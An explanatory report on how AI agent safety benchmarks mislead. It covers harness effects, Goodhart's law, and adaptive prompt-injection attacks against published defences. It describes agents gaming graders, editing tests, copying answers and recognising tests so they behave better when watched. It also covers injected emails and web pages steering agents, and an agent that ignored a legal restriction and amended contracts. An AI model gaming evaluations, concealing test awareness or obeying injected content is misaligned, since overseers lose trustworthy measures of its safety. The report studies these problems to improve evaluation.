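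Changing the wording alone also changed scores. Gringras kept the number of calls constant and varied only how strongly the review instructions told the model to look for bias. The strongest version lowered all six models' accuracy on the bias questions, by between 2.3 points (Opus) and 22.0 points (Mistral). The models more often answered that something could not be determined when the passage contained the answer. But similar instructions to look for misconceptions raised all six models' TruthfulQA scores, by up to 18.7 points. Developers therefore can't assume that adding a line about safety to a prompt will help.

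The study has limits as evidence about agents. It measured bias, flattery and excessive refusal, which are proxies for the harms that most concern a company with a payment agent, and no model in the study could send an email or move money. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test. With Opus excluded, map-reduce still lowered the average by 5.6 points.

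### Agents that can act

Three other studies from 2026 tested agents with tools in simulated workplaces. The studies used overlapping sets of models. Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the rates are dated, but the comparisons between harnesses are still informative.

ClawsBench, by Li and colleagues, has 44 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack and three other office services. In 24 of them the agent can do something harmful, such as forwarding confidential figures or deleting protected emails. The experiment covered six models and four harnesses in 33 conditions, with five runs of each task. On one common harness, OpenClaw, with full instructions, the share of these runs with an unsafe action ranged from 7% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models.

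Li and colleagues then ran four of the models in their developers' own harnesses. For three of them, the rate changed by 3 percentage points or less. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it rose from 23% on OpenClaw to 33% on Google's Gemini CLI. When the agent had instructions for using its tools but not the general rules of conduct, the rate rose from 18% on OpenClaw to 48% on Gemini CLI.

The source code of the two harnesses suggests why. OpenClaw blocks commands by default and allows only those on a short list, while Gemini CLI relies on a safety checker that lets every command through if it fails to start. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the checker alone, and the two harnesses differ in other ways.

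Instructions made an even bigger difference. With neither tool instructions nor rules of conduct, the six models on OpenClaw acted unsafely in only 0% to 4% of runs, but they also completed at most 8% of the ordinary tasks, and most never managed to use the tools. With both sets of instructions, they completed 39% to 63% of the tasks and acted unsafely in 7% to 23% of runs. An evaluator who tested only the set-up without instructions would have found every model safe because the models could do so little, and that finding would not hold for agents that can do useful work.

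HarnessAudit, by Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), has 210 tasks in eight domains, including finance and healthcare. Its main tests use teams of agents with separate permissions. The software records every tool call, every use of a file or record and every message between agents, and gives a safety score from 0 to 1, where 1 means no violations. Seven models on OpenClaw scored between 0.34 and 0.77. Three of them also ran on their developers' own harnesses:

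| Model | OpenClaw | Developer's own harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

GPT-5.4 was the safest of the three on OpenClaw and the least safe on its developer's harness, Codex. Liu and colleagues attribute its decline to the much larger number of actions it took in Codex, where it also completed more of each task. Across their tests, violations increased with the number of actions. Single agents also scored higher than teams for staying within their permitted tools (0.91 versus 0.64) and within their permitted files and records (0.85 versus 0.63).

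ClawsBench found hardly any change for the same three models. One likely reason is that it grades only the final state of its databases, so it misses cases where the agent merely opens a confidential file. HarnessAudit counts those cases.

In *CLAWSAFETY*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 120 cases, each of which hides harmful content in an instruction file, an email or a web page that the agent reads. Over 2,520 trials, they measured the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful outcome. On the OpenClaw harness, it ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. They tried only Sonnet on other harnesses, where its rate was 45.8% on one and 48.6% on the other.

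The difference between 40.0% and 48.6% could be due to chance. With 120 cases per harness, and treating the results as separate samples, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. Chance could also explain why instruction files were the most effective route of attack on OpenClaw, while emails were the most effective on a harness called Nanobot. If that difference is real, a developer who used the OpenClaw results to decide which route to defend first on Nanobot would choose the wrong one.

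### Does the model matter more than the harness?

| Study | What it measured | Different models, same harness | Same model, different harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gringras | Safe answers, four benchmarks | 67.0% to 85.2% (five models, direct) | From 15.5 points lower to 3.8 higher |
| Li and colleagues | Runs with an unsafe action, full instructions | 7% to 23% | 3 points or less for three models, 10 for the fourth |
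| Liu and colleagues | Safety score from 0 to 1 | 0.34 to 0.77 | 0.19 lower, 0.09 higher and 0.15 higher |
| Wei and colleagues | Successful attacks | 40.0% to 75.0% | 40.0% to 48.6% (one model) |

In each row, the gap between the best and worst models is larger than any change from switching harness, so choosing a safer model is a sensible first step. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's effect, because each study tried five to seven models but only two to four configurations for any one of them, and a larger group usually has a wider range. There is also an exception in ClawsBench. When its agents had only tool instructions, the rates of the four models tested on OpenClaw spanned 20 points, while switching harness changed Flash-Lite's rate by 30.

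The studies of acting agents agree with Gringras's study more than their headline findings suggest. Most changes of harness in ClawsBench had little effect, as did two of Gringras's three harnesses, and in both studies a few combinations of model and harness had large effects. Where the results differ, the main reason is probably that the harnesses control different things. Gringras's harnesses passed text between calls and had no dangerous commands to block. In the other studies, the harness also decides which commands run and how long the agent keeps working, so it has more ways to prevent or allow harm.

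ClawsBench tests agents that are closer to what a company would deploy than Gringras's are, but it is harder to tell from its results which part of the harness caused a difference, or whether a small difference is real. It compares OpenClaw with Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, complete products that differ from OpenClaw in many ways at once, and each condition has only about 120 runs of the safety tasks. Gringras wrote simple harnesses for the comparison and analysed about 2,500 answers for most combinations of model and configuration.

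### Changes smaller than a new harness

An agent's behaviour can also change when the harness stays the same and only a detail of its surroundings differs. Wei and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 on eight cases, each with five planted secrets that an attacker tries to extract. The agent leaked all 40 secrets when the workspace identified colleagues by name, but 19 when it gave only their job titles and the attacks were unchanged. They think the agent trusted an email more when the sender's name matched someone it already knew. In another sample of eight cases, lengthening the conversation from 10 turns to 40 raised the attack success rate from 50% to 75%.

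They also compared web pages that looked alike but phrased their false content differently. One page contained an instruction to update a database. Sonnet checked the claim against other sources and left the database alone. Another page contained only a statement that two records did not match, and Sonnet copied this false finding into a report for a vice-president. There were only three such pages, so the finding is tentative. If further tests confirm it, a message that reads "Harrow Paper's account number does not match the bank's records" could be more dangerous to the office agent than one that reads "change Harrow Paper's account number".

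Tool messages can have a similar effect. In ClawsBench, the simulated services displayed a warning that authentication was disabled. GPT-5.4 refused to continue because of this warning in 39 runs on OpenClaw, but carried on after seeing it on Codex. Its 7% rate of unsafe actions on OpenClaw, the lowest of any model there, therefore partly reflects a warning that might never appear in a real office.

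A safety rule can lead an agent to ignore a legitimate restriction. Li and colleagues told the agents to ignore any instructions they found inside documents, a standard precaution against attackers. In one task, a legal review contained an instruction not to amend any contracts until the clients had been notified. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, classified this restriction as an instruction inside a document and amended all five contracts.

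### What a safety result belongs to

In the HarnessAudit results, whether GPT-5.4 is safer than Claude Opus 4.6 depends on the harness. A safety result applies to a specific combination of model, harness, tools and instructions, and to the version of each. This is also true of results reported under a model's name alone, such as ShellBench's failure rates.

In these studies, results still often carried over to similar set-ups, but none of the studies offers a reliable way to predict which changes will matter. The company with the office agent should therefore record the whole configuration along with the score, and rerun the safety tests when any part of it changes. The need to retest also limits how long a certificate can stay valid.

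Recording a model's version takes more than copying its name from the settings, because a different version may have produced the answers. In February, Gringras reported that Gemini avoided sycophancy on only 6.0% of the questions, the lowest figure of the six models. The study was meant to test Gemini 3 Pro, but the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced all 2,000 Gemini answers on the sycophancy benchmark. Gringras removed those answers from the revised paper.

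## What happens to a safety benchmark once it becomes a target?

A benchmark score can become less informative even when the model, the harness and the tests all stay the same. Once developers know customers or regulators look at a score, they have a reason to raise it, and making the agent safer is often not the easiest way to do that.

### Goodhart's observation and the slogan

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. Central banks had recently begun to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between these measures and income had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals explained some of this, but the worst breakdowns were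 in the measures that banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart concluded that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control.

In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and he suggests two reasons why it often holds. People change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authorities may tolerate the manipulation because they want to claim success. The same could happen with safety tests, since a regulator that has announced a pass mark has little to gain from discovering that agents reached it with a trick. Luck may also have played a part in the 1970s. The measure that looks most stable out of several probably looks that way partly by luck, so it would look less stable later even if nobody made it a target.

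The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart did. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote his version in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. He argued that relying heavily on an indicator to make decisions corrupts the indicator and distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. For example, if everyone judges agents by how often they refuse harmful requests, a safety team may work on refusals and neglect the checks that would have caught Run B, leaving the agent less safe than it would have been without the benchmark.

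The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This claim is much stronger than Goodhart's, because he described a tendency, while Strathern's wording doesn't allow for degrees of pressure or for a measure that remains partly useful. A customer who took it literally would ignore every well-known safety score, which would usually be a mistake.

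### Four ways a score can come apart from safety

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four mechanisms, which they note do not match what the original authors discussed. The examples here use the office agent.

| Variant | What breaks the relationship | Example with a safety benchmark |
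|---|---|---|
| Regressional | A high score partly reflects luck, so choosing high scorers also means choosing lucky ones | A company tests 100 agents and buys the one with the top score |
| Extremal | The relationship held in the ordinary range, and optimization goes beyond that range | Agents that ask for approval more often make fewer wrong payments. A developer trains an agent to ask before every step, and the bookkeeper starts approving without reading |
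| Causal | A feature that accompanied safety did not cause it, so adding the feature adds no safety | Careful agents often report that they checked the account number. A developer trains an agent to write that sentence, and the grader gives it credit |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals knows the measure and acts on it | A supplier who knows which benchmark the buyer uses trains an agent on its tasks |

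These variants need different corrections. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of artificial agents, treats the regressional variant as the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows the size of the noise can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. Extremal effects are harder to foresee, since data from the ordinary range do not show where the relationship changes.

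Discounting doesn't solve the causal problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no better. The paper's experiments were not expected to capture adversarial effects, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate the measure, but models released since then are powerful enough.

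### How much of the winning score is luck?

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that for each of 100 candidate agents

score = true safety + noise

where true safety and noise are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An average agent has a true safety of 0. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal averages 2.51, which makes the best score about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 on average.

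To find the winner's true safety, multiply its score by the share of the variance that comes from true safety:

expected true safety = score × (variance of true safety ÷ variance of score)

Here the share is one half, so the winner's true safety averages only 1.77. The other half of its score is luck.

The winner is still a good choice. An agent picked at random would have an average true safety of 0, and the safest of the 100 averages 2.51, so choosing by score achieves about 70% of the possible improvement. A certificate based on the score would be much less reliable. If it requires a true safety of at least 3, an agent that scores 3.55 has only about a 4% chance of meeting that requirement.

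The result depends on how noisy the benchmark is:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Winner's average score | Winner's average true safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 |

With a noisier benchmark, the top score is higher but the agent that earns it is less safe. A high top score is therefore not evidence that the benchmark is good.

The calculation assumes that the candidates are independent, that their scores are equally noisy and that the buyer uses no other information. Real candidates are often versions of a few underlying models, so their strengths and errors overlap. The noise also includes anything that makes the score differ from true safety, such as unrepresentative tasks. Rerunning the benchmark measures only the variation between runs, so in practice the Bayesian discount is partly a guess.

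The assumption that the errors were normal matters even more, since it makes very large errors extremely rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies how the correlation between a measure and the goal among the top scorers changes as selection becomes stricter. With normal errors, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the errors are exponentially distributed and the goal has an upper limit, higher scores eventually bring no further improvement. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation becomes negative, and further selection does harm.

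They also give rough limits on how selective one can safely be when errors have thick tails. If the overall correlation between the measure and the goal is 0.9, one should select at least about the top 49% of candidates, and if it is 0.99, at least the top 14%. Selecting the top 1%, as in picking the best of 100 agents, would require a correlation of 0.99995, but the correlation in the worked example is 0.71.

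A small change to that example shows why large errors matter so much. Suppose one agent in 50 has learned a trick that adds 10 points to its score and is unrelated to its safety. There is an 87% chance that at least one of the 100 candidates has the trick, and if so, a candidate with the trick will almost certainly win. The winner's average score rises to about 9.8, while its average true safety falls from 1.77 to about 0.56.

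The result would be worse if unsafe agents were the most likely to have such a trick, which seems plausible for an agent that tampers with its own test. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where large errors are most common when the goal's value is lowest. In that case, the expected value of the goal can fall without limit as selection becomes stricter.

### Where the pressure comes from

Developers put pressure on a benchmark whenever they choose among models by score. Suppose a developer makes 50 versions of the office agent, all with a true pass rate of 90%, and runs each on the same 200 tasks. If the versions fail independently, the top scorer will pass about 94.5%, even though nobody trained on the tasks and all the versions are equally good. Developers also choose prompts and harnesses by score. A company that buys the top-scoring agent applies the same pressure, even if no developer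 has seen the benchmark.

Training on the test, or on tasks like it, is a stronger form of pressure. Published tasks and answers end up on web pages, which end up in training data. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) discusses "bench-maxxing", or fine-tuning models on the formats and environments of benchmarks. The paper also offers the hypothesis that a model that has learned how benchmarks generally work may score higher on one whose tasks it has never seen. If this is right, keeping the tasks out of the training data will not be enough to prevent inflated scores.

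Such training can still make an agent somewhat safer, but the score will exaggerate by how much.

Finally, the agent can interfere with the grading during the test, or behave differently because it has recognised that it is being tested.

### Agents that exploit the grader

NIST's 2025 account of cheating in agent evaluations collects cases from several evaluators. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, saw models change the tests or scoring code, or find the answer the grader used. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and when Scale AI blocked a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks to measure cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

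NIST counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the model broke no stated rule and had no way to infer that intent. This standard would be too harsh for judging an agent's character, but it is sensible for measurement because the score is misleading whether or not the model was at fault.

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) tested how much such exploits could raise benchmark scores. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent study a benchmark's software, list its weaknesses and build an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The exploit may use only information and actions available to an ordinary agent during the test. The team audited ten popular agent benchmarks, including ones for software repair, web browsing and desktop computing. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on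 nine of them without solving a single task.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The most damaging were design errors, such as an environment shared by the agent and the grader, or a grader that relied on results the agent could alter. Safety benchmarks can have the same weakness. If the office agent can edit the payment log that the grader reads, a pass shows only that the log looks right.

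An audit like this can miss exploits, so failing to find one is weak evidence that none exists. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an earlier version of the audit. The audit's score on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, rose from 73% in April to above 90% by May.

BenchJack's results are also a poor guide to how often agents cheat when nobody asks them to. Wang and colleagues cite METR's finding that two models from 2025, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cheated unprompted in more than 30% of evaluation runs. They also cite a coding model with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' own records of later fixes.

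*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found only a weak positive relationship between reasoning effort and the rate of exploits, and the strength of that relationship varied a lot between models.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, can make the model look safer than it is, even when the grader is secure and the tasks are secret. *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from the policy institute IAPS, describes two ways this could happen. The model may deliberately underperform in a test of dangerous abilities. In a test of how it tends to behave, it may appear more honest or cooperative than it would be in real use.

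Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways:

1. **Asking the model.** *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had small models classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their reasoning. Another model then sorted the explanations by the clue they relied on, such as the format of the task or a memory of it.
2. **Reading what the model writes.** A judge model searches its reasoning and answers for remarks about a test.
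3. **Probing.** Researchers look for a direction in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that separates test prompts from real ones.
4. **Steering.** They push the activations along that direction and see whether the model's output changes.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared reading, probing and steering on open-weight models, whose internals anyone can inspect. They found the direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or a test. They then used it as a probe to distinguish real conversations from honesty benchmark questions. Given one prompt of each kind, the probe ranked them correctly more than 70% of the time in all six models, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the best-scoring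 layer of each model.

The judge found no sign of test awareness in 93.9% to 99.8% of the models' responses to the honesty benchmark. The probe hardly predicted which responses would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for four of the six models the best correlation was no better than that of a random direction. Steering towards the test side did increase such remarks in most of the steered models, so the direction has some connection with what a model writes. But a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it has not recognised one.

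Estimates of how often models say they are being tested vary with the model and the task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found an extremely low rate in leading models, though only part of the reasoning was visible for most of them. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such remarks from most open-weight models in scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. By contrast, Bharadwaj, describing work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, reports that newer open-weight models remark on tests more often. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model remarked on being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

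The evidence on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested is mixed. The clearest effect comes from telling them outright. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers, then added a note to every prompt saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation of the model's behaviour. The note greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. Models can therefore behave better when told they are being tested, but this result doesn't show how often they work that out for themselves.

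Suppressing test awareness is a more direct way to find out how it affects behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed several internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the feature for "fake or suspicious content" was suppressed, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. One explanation is that the model had behaved well because it recognised the test. But a feature that responds to suspicious content may also help a model notice a fraudulent invoice, so suppressing it could make the model less careful in real use too.

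Goodfire and the UK institute concluded that stated evaluation awareness inflates measured safety, but they directly tested cause and effect in only one model on one benchmark. Heidari and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that evaluation awareness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

These results may conflict partly because a model can recognise a test and still misjudge its purpose. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the reasoning of one model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought a prompt was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the prompt was testing its limits. An experiment that suppresses both beliefs at once could find a small average effect even if each belief has a large one, because the two effects could cancel out, as the opposite changes in sycophancy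 did in Gringras's study. It is reasonable to suspect that test awareness inflates the office agent's safety score, but there is no reliable estimate of how much.

### Remedies and their costs

Securing the grader is the most direct response to exploits. Wang and colleagues had a coding agent repair each benchmark after BenchJack had broken it. The original exploits hardly worked after the repairs, but BenchJack found new ones, and the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had better designs, including strong isolation between agent and grader. After up to three rounds of repair, the share was below 10% on all four and zero on two. If a repair affects scores, new results cannot be compared with old ones until someone reruns the older agents.

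Abdelnabi and colleagues propose having an agent try to cheat on a benchmark with a fixed budget, such as $10,000, and treating the benchmark as secure for practical purposes if the agent fails. They also recommend canaries, random values hidden where an honest agent would have no reason to look. If one appears in an agent's output, the agent's score is suspect. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes checking for cheating afterwards with AI reviewers, which read the record of each run using a list of known tricks for that benchmark and a general category for new ones. Canaries and transcript review leave the tasks unchanged, so scores can still be compared, but both can miss a trick that leaves no obvious trace.

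Keeping the test items private protects against training on them and looking up the answers. It does nothing about a weak grader, because the agent can still exploit it during the test, and it may not help much against training on the benchmark's format. Privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the tasks. If CORE-Bench had been private, the grading faults that lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score might have gone unnoticed. Scores can also be compared only among the agents that whoever holds the items agrees to test.

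Refreshing the items deals with leaks that have already happened and keeps the benchmark relevant. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes as people's purchases do. New items can come from people, from software that generates them, or from recent real conversations. But changing the items makes scores harder to compare. An agent that scored 94% in March and 88% in September may have become worse or may have faced harder questions. Evaluators can separate these two explanations by running some older agents on the new items, if those agents are still available. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using a stable set of tasks for comparison over time alongside a changing set, but developers can keep tuning their agents to the stable set.

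Private items still wear out if developers can query them repeatedly, as the example of the 50 versions shows. The simplest remedy is to limit the number of submissions. A cleverer one is the reusable holdout, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2015. It works as follows:

1. The developer has an open practice set, and the evaluator keeps a secret set drawn from the same population.
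2. For each new version of the agent, the evaluator's software compares the scores on the two sets.
3. If they are close, the software returns the practice score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the secret set.
4. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the secret score with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, the evaluator needs a new secret set.

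Developers can therefore make many more queries than they could if the evaluator returned the exact secret score. But the noise makes the scores less precise. If it is typically two points, nobody can tell which of two agents one point apart is better. The method also protects only against fitting the agent to particular items. It assumes that the secret items resemble real use and that the grader works.

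Using several benchmarks reduces the effect of luck. If the company averages four scores whose noise is independent, the standard deviation of the noise falls by half, and the true safety of the highest-scoring of 100 agents rises from 1.77 to 2.24. Averaging does not remove errors that the benchmarks share, such as those that arise when an agent can recognise all four by the same clue or exploit them in the same way.

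Somebody also has to decide how much each benchmark counts, and since safety benchmarks rank models differently, the weights can determine which model ranks first. Once the weights are public, the weighted average becomes a new target, and Manheim and Garrabrant note that the dynamics are similar with multiple metrics as with one. Setting a minimum for each benchmark stops a developer from offsetting a bad result on payments with a good one on refusals, but it doesn't produce a single ranking, which was much of the appeal of a safety score.

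### What if nobody has optimised for the benchmark?

One might object that Goodhart's law explains too little, because it applies only when there is pressure on the measure, and some benchmarks mislead people without any. Suppose the company writes its own 200 tasks, shows them to nobody, and runs them once on an agent it has already bought. The company did not choose the agent by its score, and the developer could not train on the tasks. Suppose also that the agent neither exploits the grader nor recognises that it is being tested. Luck is then as likely to lower the score as to raise it, and no version of Goodhart's law gives a reason to distrust the result.

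The objection is correct, but it does not make the score evidence of safety. The agent can still misdirect Harrow Paper's payment if none of the 200 tasks involves a supplier that has changed banks. The tasks never measured that part of safety, so no relationship between it and the score has broken down. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed have the same limit from the day they come out, because they test only risks defined in advance.

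A benchmark can also give the wrong weight to the risks it covers. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the rate at which a model fails to refuse a kind of request by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of requests for sexual content, a sevenfold difference. But requests for sexual content were also far more common, appearing in 5.93% of real conversations against 0.05% for self-harm. Multiplying the figures gives an unrefused self-harm request in roughly one conversation in 90,000 and an unrefused request for sexual content in one in 110, a difference of about 800 times. The refusal rates alone don't show this gap, even if nobody has gamed the benchmark. The calculation leaves out how harmful each response would be.

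Evaluators can often tell the two problems apart by writing new tasks of the same kinds as the old ones. Suppose an agent passes 98% of the old tasks. If it passes only 85% of equally difficult new ones, pressure has probably inflated the original score. If it passes 97% of the new tasks but still misdirects payments in the office, the tasks are probably missing something that matters there. More secrecy would help in the first case, but in the second the company needs different kinds of tasks, which secrecy won't help it identify.

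## How far does the comparison with computer security hold?

Secret, well-chosen tasks that nobody has optimised for can give a fair estimate of how an agent handles ordinary work, but they are a poor guide to what a fraudster can do, because his requests aren't ordinary. Computer security experts have dealt with such opponents for decades, and AI researchers have borrowed their argument that surviving a list of known attacks proves little. The argument is sound for attacks, but an agent can also fail in many ways that involve no attacker.

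### Why a pass rate does not limit a new attack

An attacker looks for the execution chain on which the agent does worst, while a benchmark usually reports an average. Suppose a fraudster could send the office agent any of 1,000 emails about changed bank details, and the agent always falls for one of them and never for the others. If p₁, p₂, … p₁₀₀₀ are the chances that each email works, then

average case = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀) ÷ 1,000 = 0.1%

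worst case = the largest of p₁, p₂, … p₁₀₀₀ = 100%

A benchmark that contains 200 of these emails, picked at random, has an 80% chance of missing the one that works and giving the agent a perfect score. The average is the right measure for genuine invoices, which aren't chosen to exploit the agent's weaknesses, but only the worst case matters once a fraudster has found the email that works.

The attacker also moves second, because a developer has to release a defence before anyone can study and attack it. Security engineers therefore assume that the attacker knows how the system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. This assumption is realistic for the office agent. A fraudster can subscribe to the same product, connect it to his own mailbox and practise until an email works, so the company sees only the final version of the email.

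A pass rate on fixed attacks doesn't limit how often a new attack can succeed. Because the fixed attacks existed before the test, the developer may have built the defence to stop exactly those. An attacker finds a new attack by searching for whatever the defence doesn't stop.

### Penetrate-and-patch

Around 1970, the US military had "tiger teams" try to break into its shared computers. The teams usually got in, and after the manufacturers repaired the holes, another team usually got in too. Critics called this cycle "penetrate and patch" and concluded that it would never show a system to be secure, because a team that failed to break in might only have looked in the wrong place. In a 1972 report to the US Air Force, James Anderson instead recommended that one central mechanism check every access and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

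Machine learning has since gone through a similar cycle. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a decade of work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Researchers published defences at leading conferences, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that one successful attack can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because a claim of security concerns the future and the first successful attack may not have happened yet. For the same reason, a period without successful attacks cannot refute the claim that a system is insecure.

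Herley mainly targets the second kind of claim, that a certain measure is necessary for security. To refute such a claim, one would have to observe that a system without the measure is secure, which nobody can do. New attacks can therefore add to the list of necessary measures, but no evidence can remove any. Herley reports using a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one.

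Comparing agent safety with computer security can lead to claims that no test could count against, such as the warning that every agent without a particular filter will eventually be hacked. Herley recommends stating the conditions under which a security measure should make an observable difference. For example, the claim "With this filter, fewer than 5% of attackers who can send 150 emails will get a payment out of the agent this quarter" is worth testing because it could turn out to be false.

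### What happens when the attacker adapts

In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the attack, then revises it after each failure. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried such attacks on 12 published defences. Some of these guard against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful output, and others guard against prompt injection by third parties.

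Their automated attacks work in a loop in which software proposes attacks, scores the results and uses the most promising ones to propose more. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, the team chose the method that seemed most likely to succeed. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

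Knowing a defence's design helped attackers but was not essential. One defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The automated search beat it 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% of the time with full information. In a selected group of scenarios, the human participants collectively succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

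Studies from 2026 found the same gap on newer systems. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected web pages containing injections, most of them from real websites, and gave seven browser agents 1,024 tasks on these pages. They first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, one model examined the agent's actions and another rewrote the injection, for up to 64 attempts in all. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested adaptive attacks against five defences that stopped nearly all fixed attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent. The adaptive attacks regained some success against four of the five.

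| Target | Study | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two defences that change the prompt | Nasr and colleagues | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | Nasr and colleagues | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard, a separate detector | *AutoDojo* | 0% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.49% | 65.23% |
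| Kimi K2 | *BrowseSafe++* | 0.59% | 95.41% |

The *BrowseSafe++* figures compare one attempt with up to 64, so part of the increase may come from repetition alone. They still show that fixed attacks can be misleading even for choosing between models. Kimi K2 looked more than three times as safe as Sonnet 5 on fixed attacks, but after the attacks were adapted, it was the weakest of the seven agents and Sonnet 5 was the strongest.

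The success rate of attacks also depends on the kind of harm intended. Adaptive attacks on Sonnet 5 succeeded in 40.57% of tasks when the goal was to corrupt the agent's answer, but in only 7.90% when the agent had to change something, such as a file or a message. The lower figure is more relevant to a payment agent, though it would still be alarming for a company that receives fraudulent emails every week.

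Success rates for adaptive attacks are not upper limits either, because a defence that survives one adaptive attack may still fall to a better one. Nasr and colleagues broke PIGuard 71% of the time, while *AutoDojo* reports a success rate of 28.0%. Nasr and colleagues also broke MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, but *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports adaptive rates no higher than 50.0% for a group of defences that included both. The set-ups differed, so attack strength may not explain the whole gap.

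Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, measured directly how much the attacker's ability matters. Their attacker is a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams, which share notes and can see one another's best attempts. The table gives the percentage of 100 scenarios in which each of two Google models resisted 150 attempts.

| Model behind the attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted | Gemini 4 Argon resisted |
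|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 76% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 77% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 34% | 87% |

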